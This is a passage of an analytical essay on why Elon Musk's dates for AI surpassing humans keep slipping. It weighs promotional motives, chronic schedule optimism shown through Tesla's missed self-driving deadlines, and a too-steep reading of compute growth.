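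Some of Musk's predictions came at convenient moments. In October 2024, he told an investment conference in Riyadh that AI would soon do anything a human can, while xAI was reportedly in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $40 billion. It had raised $6 billion at a $24 billion valuation earlier that year (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance*). Musk spoke at Davos 11 days before SpaceX's purchase of xAI took effect. SpaceX published its prospectus on 20 May 2026, and investors expected trading to begin in June, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). In June and July, Musk gave new dates for when AI would surpass humanity.

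Timing like this does not prove a motive, because xAI has been raising money or changing owners for much of its existence. The periods within three months of just three events (the talks of October 2024, the purchase of February 2026 and the listing planned for June 2026) cover about 16 of the 40 months from July 2023 to November 2026, or 40%. Musk made about twenty dated statements about the one-human and all-humans thresholds in those 40 months, and about half of them fall within these periods. Chance alone would put about eight there, and an excess of two is far too small to show that he timed the statements to the events.

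In the months before the listing, Musk's earliest date for the one-human threshold moved later, from 2026 at Davos to 2027 in court. This also counts against the idea that he uses dates to sell shares, because he would then have reason to bring them closer before a sale. But he may have been cautious for other reasons, since he was under oath and US rules restrict what executives may say in public before a company sells shares.

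SpaceX's prospectus made far more cautious claims about AI than Musk did. Its glossary defines "booster catch", "lunar mass driver" and "Kardashev Type II", a civilisation that uses all the energy of its star, but neither AGI nor superintelligence. SpaceX defined AI only as technology that enables machines to learn, solve problems and act with growing autonomy. It warned investors that the timelines for its products "may be longer than we currently anticipate". It expected the next generation of Grok to have "multiple trillions of parameters" and described this as a "step change" in reasoning and overall intelligence, as quoted in *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026). A "step change" is too vague to disprove, whereas Musk had written that Grok 5 "will be AGI or something indistinguishable from AGI".

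The same gap appears between Musk's and SpaceX's statements about data centres in space, which can be compared directly. In January 2026 Musk called such data centres "a no-brainer" and expected space to be the cheapest place for AI within two to three years. Three months later, SpaceX cautioned in a draft of the prospectus that they might never be commercially viable, according to The Star's *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). Lawyers list even remote risks in such documents to protect the company from lawsuits, so the caution is not an admission that Musk's dates are false. It does show that he speaks more boldly where a mistake has milder consequences. The consequences for Tesla have been small so far. In September 2024 a US judge dismissed an investor lawsuit over his self-driving dates, accepting that the statements were "corporate puffery",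 meaning optimism too vague for anyone to rely on.

SOC Investment Group complained that SpaceX's prospectus omitted Musk's March 2026 post about rebuilding xAI and did not discuss whether xAI's assets had lost value, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. Musk was franker about the rebuilding than the prospectus was, and he also told the public that Grok was behind Claude. He probably would not have said either if he cared only about the share price.

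Praising Claude conflicts less with Musk's interests than it appears to, however. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to Axios, or $15 billion a year. That is nearly five times what SpaceX's whole AI division earned in 2025. Musk now profits from demand for AI even when a competitor builds the better model, so a forecast about AI in general also promotes his business.

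Promotion explains why Musk has little incentive to be careful, and it fits his five-year horizon, which never shrinks. It does not explain the timing of his statements or his candour about Grok. Marcus's account also does not fit the summer of 2023, when Musk had a new company to promote but gave his most distant dates since founding it.

### Optimism about schedules

Musk may instead believe his dates and be bad at estimating how long things take. Quiroz-Gutierrez quoted him calling himself "pathologically optimistic", and when he presented Tesla's Cybercab in October 2024, he said, "I tend to be a little optimistic with time frames."

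If this is right, he should make the same mistake on all sorts of projects, including those where everyone can see the mistake within months, and he does. In 2017, Tesla's production of the Model 3 in its first quarter on the market was 84% below his prediction (Wieczner, 2018, *Elon Musk Admits Mistakes Caused Tesla’s Model 3 Production Delays*). Tesla publishes its output every quarter, so he could not have hidden the miss, and a salesman who knew the truth would have made a vaguer prediction.

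The investor-research firm Hudson Labs (2026) has scored Musk's predictions about Tesla since 2019. Of the 44 it lists from February 2019 to January 2022 that have a clear result, eight came true on time. Many of the others came true late. Tesla delivered the redesigned Model S ten days after his deadline, opened its factory near Berlin less than three months late, and delivered the first Cybertrucks 23 months late. In a few cases, Tesla did better than he had forecast. It began producing the Model Y in January 2020, when he had promised it by that summer, and its deliveries grew by 87% in 2021, when he had said more than 50%. Marcus's claim that Musk's errors are always too optimistic is therefore too strong, though most of them are.

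Musk's predictions about self-driving did much worse. He has made at least 37 with dates, starting in September 2013. Twenty-eight failed, four came true in part, two came true and three fall due at the end of this month. He made both successful predictions at most about three months ahead. One was that a new Tesla would drive itself from the factory to a customer's home in June 2025, and the other was that production of the Cybercab would start in April 2026. Many of the failures repeat one belief with a new date, so they aren't all separate mistakes.

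| When he said it | What he predicted | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | complete autonomy in about two years | December 2017 |
| November 2018 | full self-driving "next year" | end of 2019 |
| July 2020 | the basic functions of a car that drives itself anywhere | end of 2020 |
| January 2021 | a car more reliable than a human driver | end of 2021 |
| May 2023 | full autonomy | end of 2023 |
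| April 2025 | passengers able to sleep on the way, in many US cities | end of 2025 |

Between the first row and the last, the predicted date moved back 96 months over 112 months, a slippage rate of 0.86. From July 2020 to April 2025 it moved back 60 months over 57, a rate of just over 1. The tests vary a little from row to row, but for years he was in effect predicting "this year". His date for AI exceeding all humans has moved in the same way, but with a five-year horizon.

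When Musk made his December 2015 forecast, he considered a car that could drive on any road in any conditions fairly easy to build, according to Korosec (2015) in *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years*. In October 2016 he promised that a Tesla would drive from Los Angeles to New York without anyone touching the controls, in a demonstration by the end of 2017. In February 2018 he said Tesla could probably do it in three months, "six months at the outside". By May 2019 he was promising it for the end of that year. The drive did not happen by any of those dates.

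Many people concluded that Musk had lied to raise Tesla's share price. CleanTechnica's *Honest Thinking*, which went through the same promises, thought he had believed them, and found it harder to explain why a supposed expert would. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s Worst Predictions and Broken Promises of the Past 15 Years*, published just after the Tangen interview, also thought he was sincere about AGI, while listing the robotaxis he had promised for 2020. The Los Angeles drive is better evidence than these impressions, because it was a single journey with a deadline 14 months away, and anyone could see that it had not happened.

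At a closed meeting in December 2025, Musk reportedly told xAI's employees that the company might reach AGI in 2026, the same year he was naming in public. This is better evidence that he believed the date than his public statements are, because if the date had been only for investors, he might have given his engineers a more realistic one to plan by. But he may also have wanted to hurry his employees, as he had wanted to hurry OpenAI's founders with his 2016 email.

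Tesla eventually delivered some of what Musk had promised. It began paid robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025 with about ten cars, each with an employee in the front seat to supervise, according to Hudson Labs. By November 2026 its cars were carrying passengers without a supervisor in eight cities in Texas and Florida. In April 2019 Musk had predicted more than a million robotaxis for the following year. Privately owned Teslas still need an attentive driver, and *Elon Musk’s Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* (CleanTechnica, June 2026) observed that his dates had been wrong for about a decade and still were.

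This history helps explain why investors put up with missed dates. The Star's *Inside SpaceX's IPO* (2026) carried a warning not to bet against Musk, because he may turn out to be "crazy like a fox" and get things done. Someone who expects a project to take two years may finish it in ten, but might never have started if they had expected it to take that long. That is a good argument for optimism in an engineer, but it doesn't help anyone who has to decide how soon to prepare for superintelligence.

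Optimism about schedules accounts for Grok's late releases as well as Tesla's delays. It is less obviously relevant to Musk's main AI forecasts, because most of them are about the whole industry, and he does not manage OpenAI's or Anthropic's schedule. He may be generalising from his own companies, as he did in 2020 when he cited his experience at Tesla. In July 2023 he said of self-driving, "I've been wrong in the past, I may be wrong this time," and that prediction also proved wrong. Given his sincerity, it is odd that he hardly ever adds a few years to his dates to correct for their usually being early.

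### A trend read too steeply

The most favourable explanation is that Musk was right about where AI was heading and somewhat wrong about how fast. This explanation is stronger now than it was at the end of 2025, because the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came years before forecasters expected it, and Shane Legg has since shortened his timeline. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had changed his mind even before the proof. In an interview published in early September 2026, he said that a year earlier he had not thought the field was on a short path to superintelligence, but added, "Now I think it may happen."

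Marcus listed this remark among Altman's "whoppers" and recalled that, 13 months before, Altman had said GPT-5 could do anything a PhD could. Altman also sells AI, so his change of mind is open to the same suspicion as Musk's dates. But 2026 also surprised people with no shares to sell, and the proof does not depend on anyone's motives.

This explanation makes a prediction that one can work out. Suppose Musk assumes that AI's computing power grows A times a year, and it really grows g times. Each year he expects to cover a distance of log A towards the threshold, and AI covers only log g. If he measures the remaining distance correctly each time but never corrects his growth rate, his date slips at a steady rate of

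1 − (log g ÷ log A).

Epoch AI's figure for g is 3.3. The formula gives a slippage rate of 0.48 with the tenfold yearly growth that Musk usually cites, and 0.61 with tenfold growth every nine months, the pace he settled on with Tangen. The slippage rate for his early one-human date was 0.57, between the two.

The evidence is too weak to justify reading much into so close a match. The match rests on two statements and ignores better software, and the date moved in one jump instead of a little each month. Misreading the growth rate can explain why Musk's date for AI exceeding any one human slipped by about half a month per month, but not why his date for AI exceeding all humans combined stayed five years away. That date slipped by a full month per month, a rate of 1, which the formula gives only if log g is zero. That would mean no growth at all, when AI's computing power was more than tripling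 every year.

It is also unclear whether Musk learned from the evidence. By late 2025 he could have looked up how fast the hardware had grown, yet on *Moonshots* he still assumed tenfold improvement a year. He moved his dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, which suggests that he was extending the latest and steepest part of the curve. Doing so usually gives a date that is too early.

So far, Musk's revisions have made his forecasts worse. In July 2023 he expected superintelligence by mid-2029 at the latest, which may still prove right. Nine months later he gave an earlier date, which has already proved wrong. If AI passes the one-human threshold in 2028, his first forecast will have been right, unlike almost all of his updates.

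If superhuman AI arrives in 2027, Musk's Davos limit will have held, and his guess to Tangen will have been about two years early. Flavio Villanustre, who in the same month as that guess thought it highly unlikely within ten years, will have been at least six years too late, leaving aside his added requirement that the AI be conscious.
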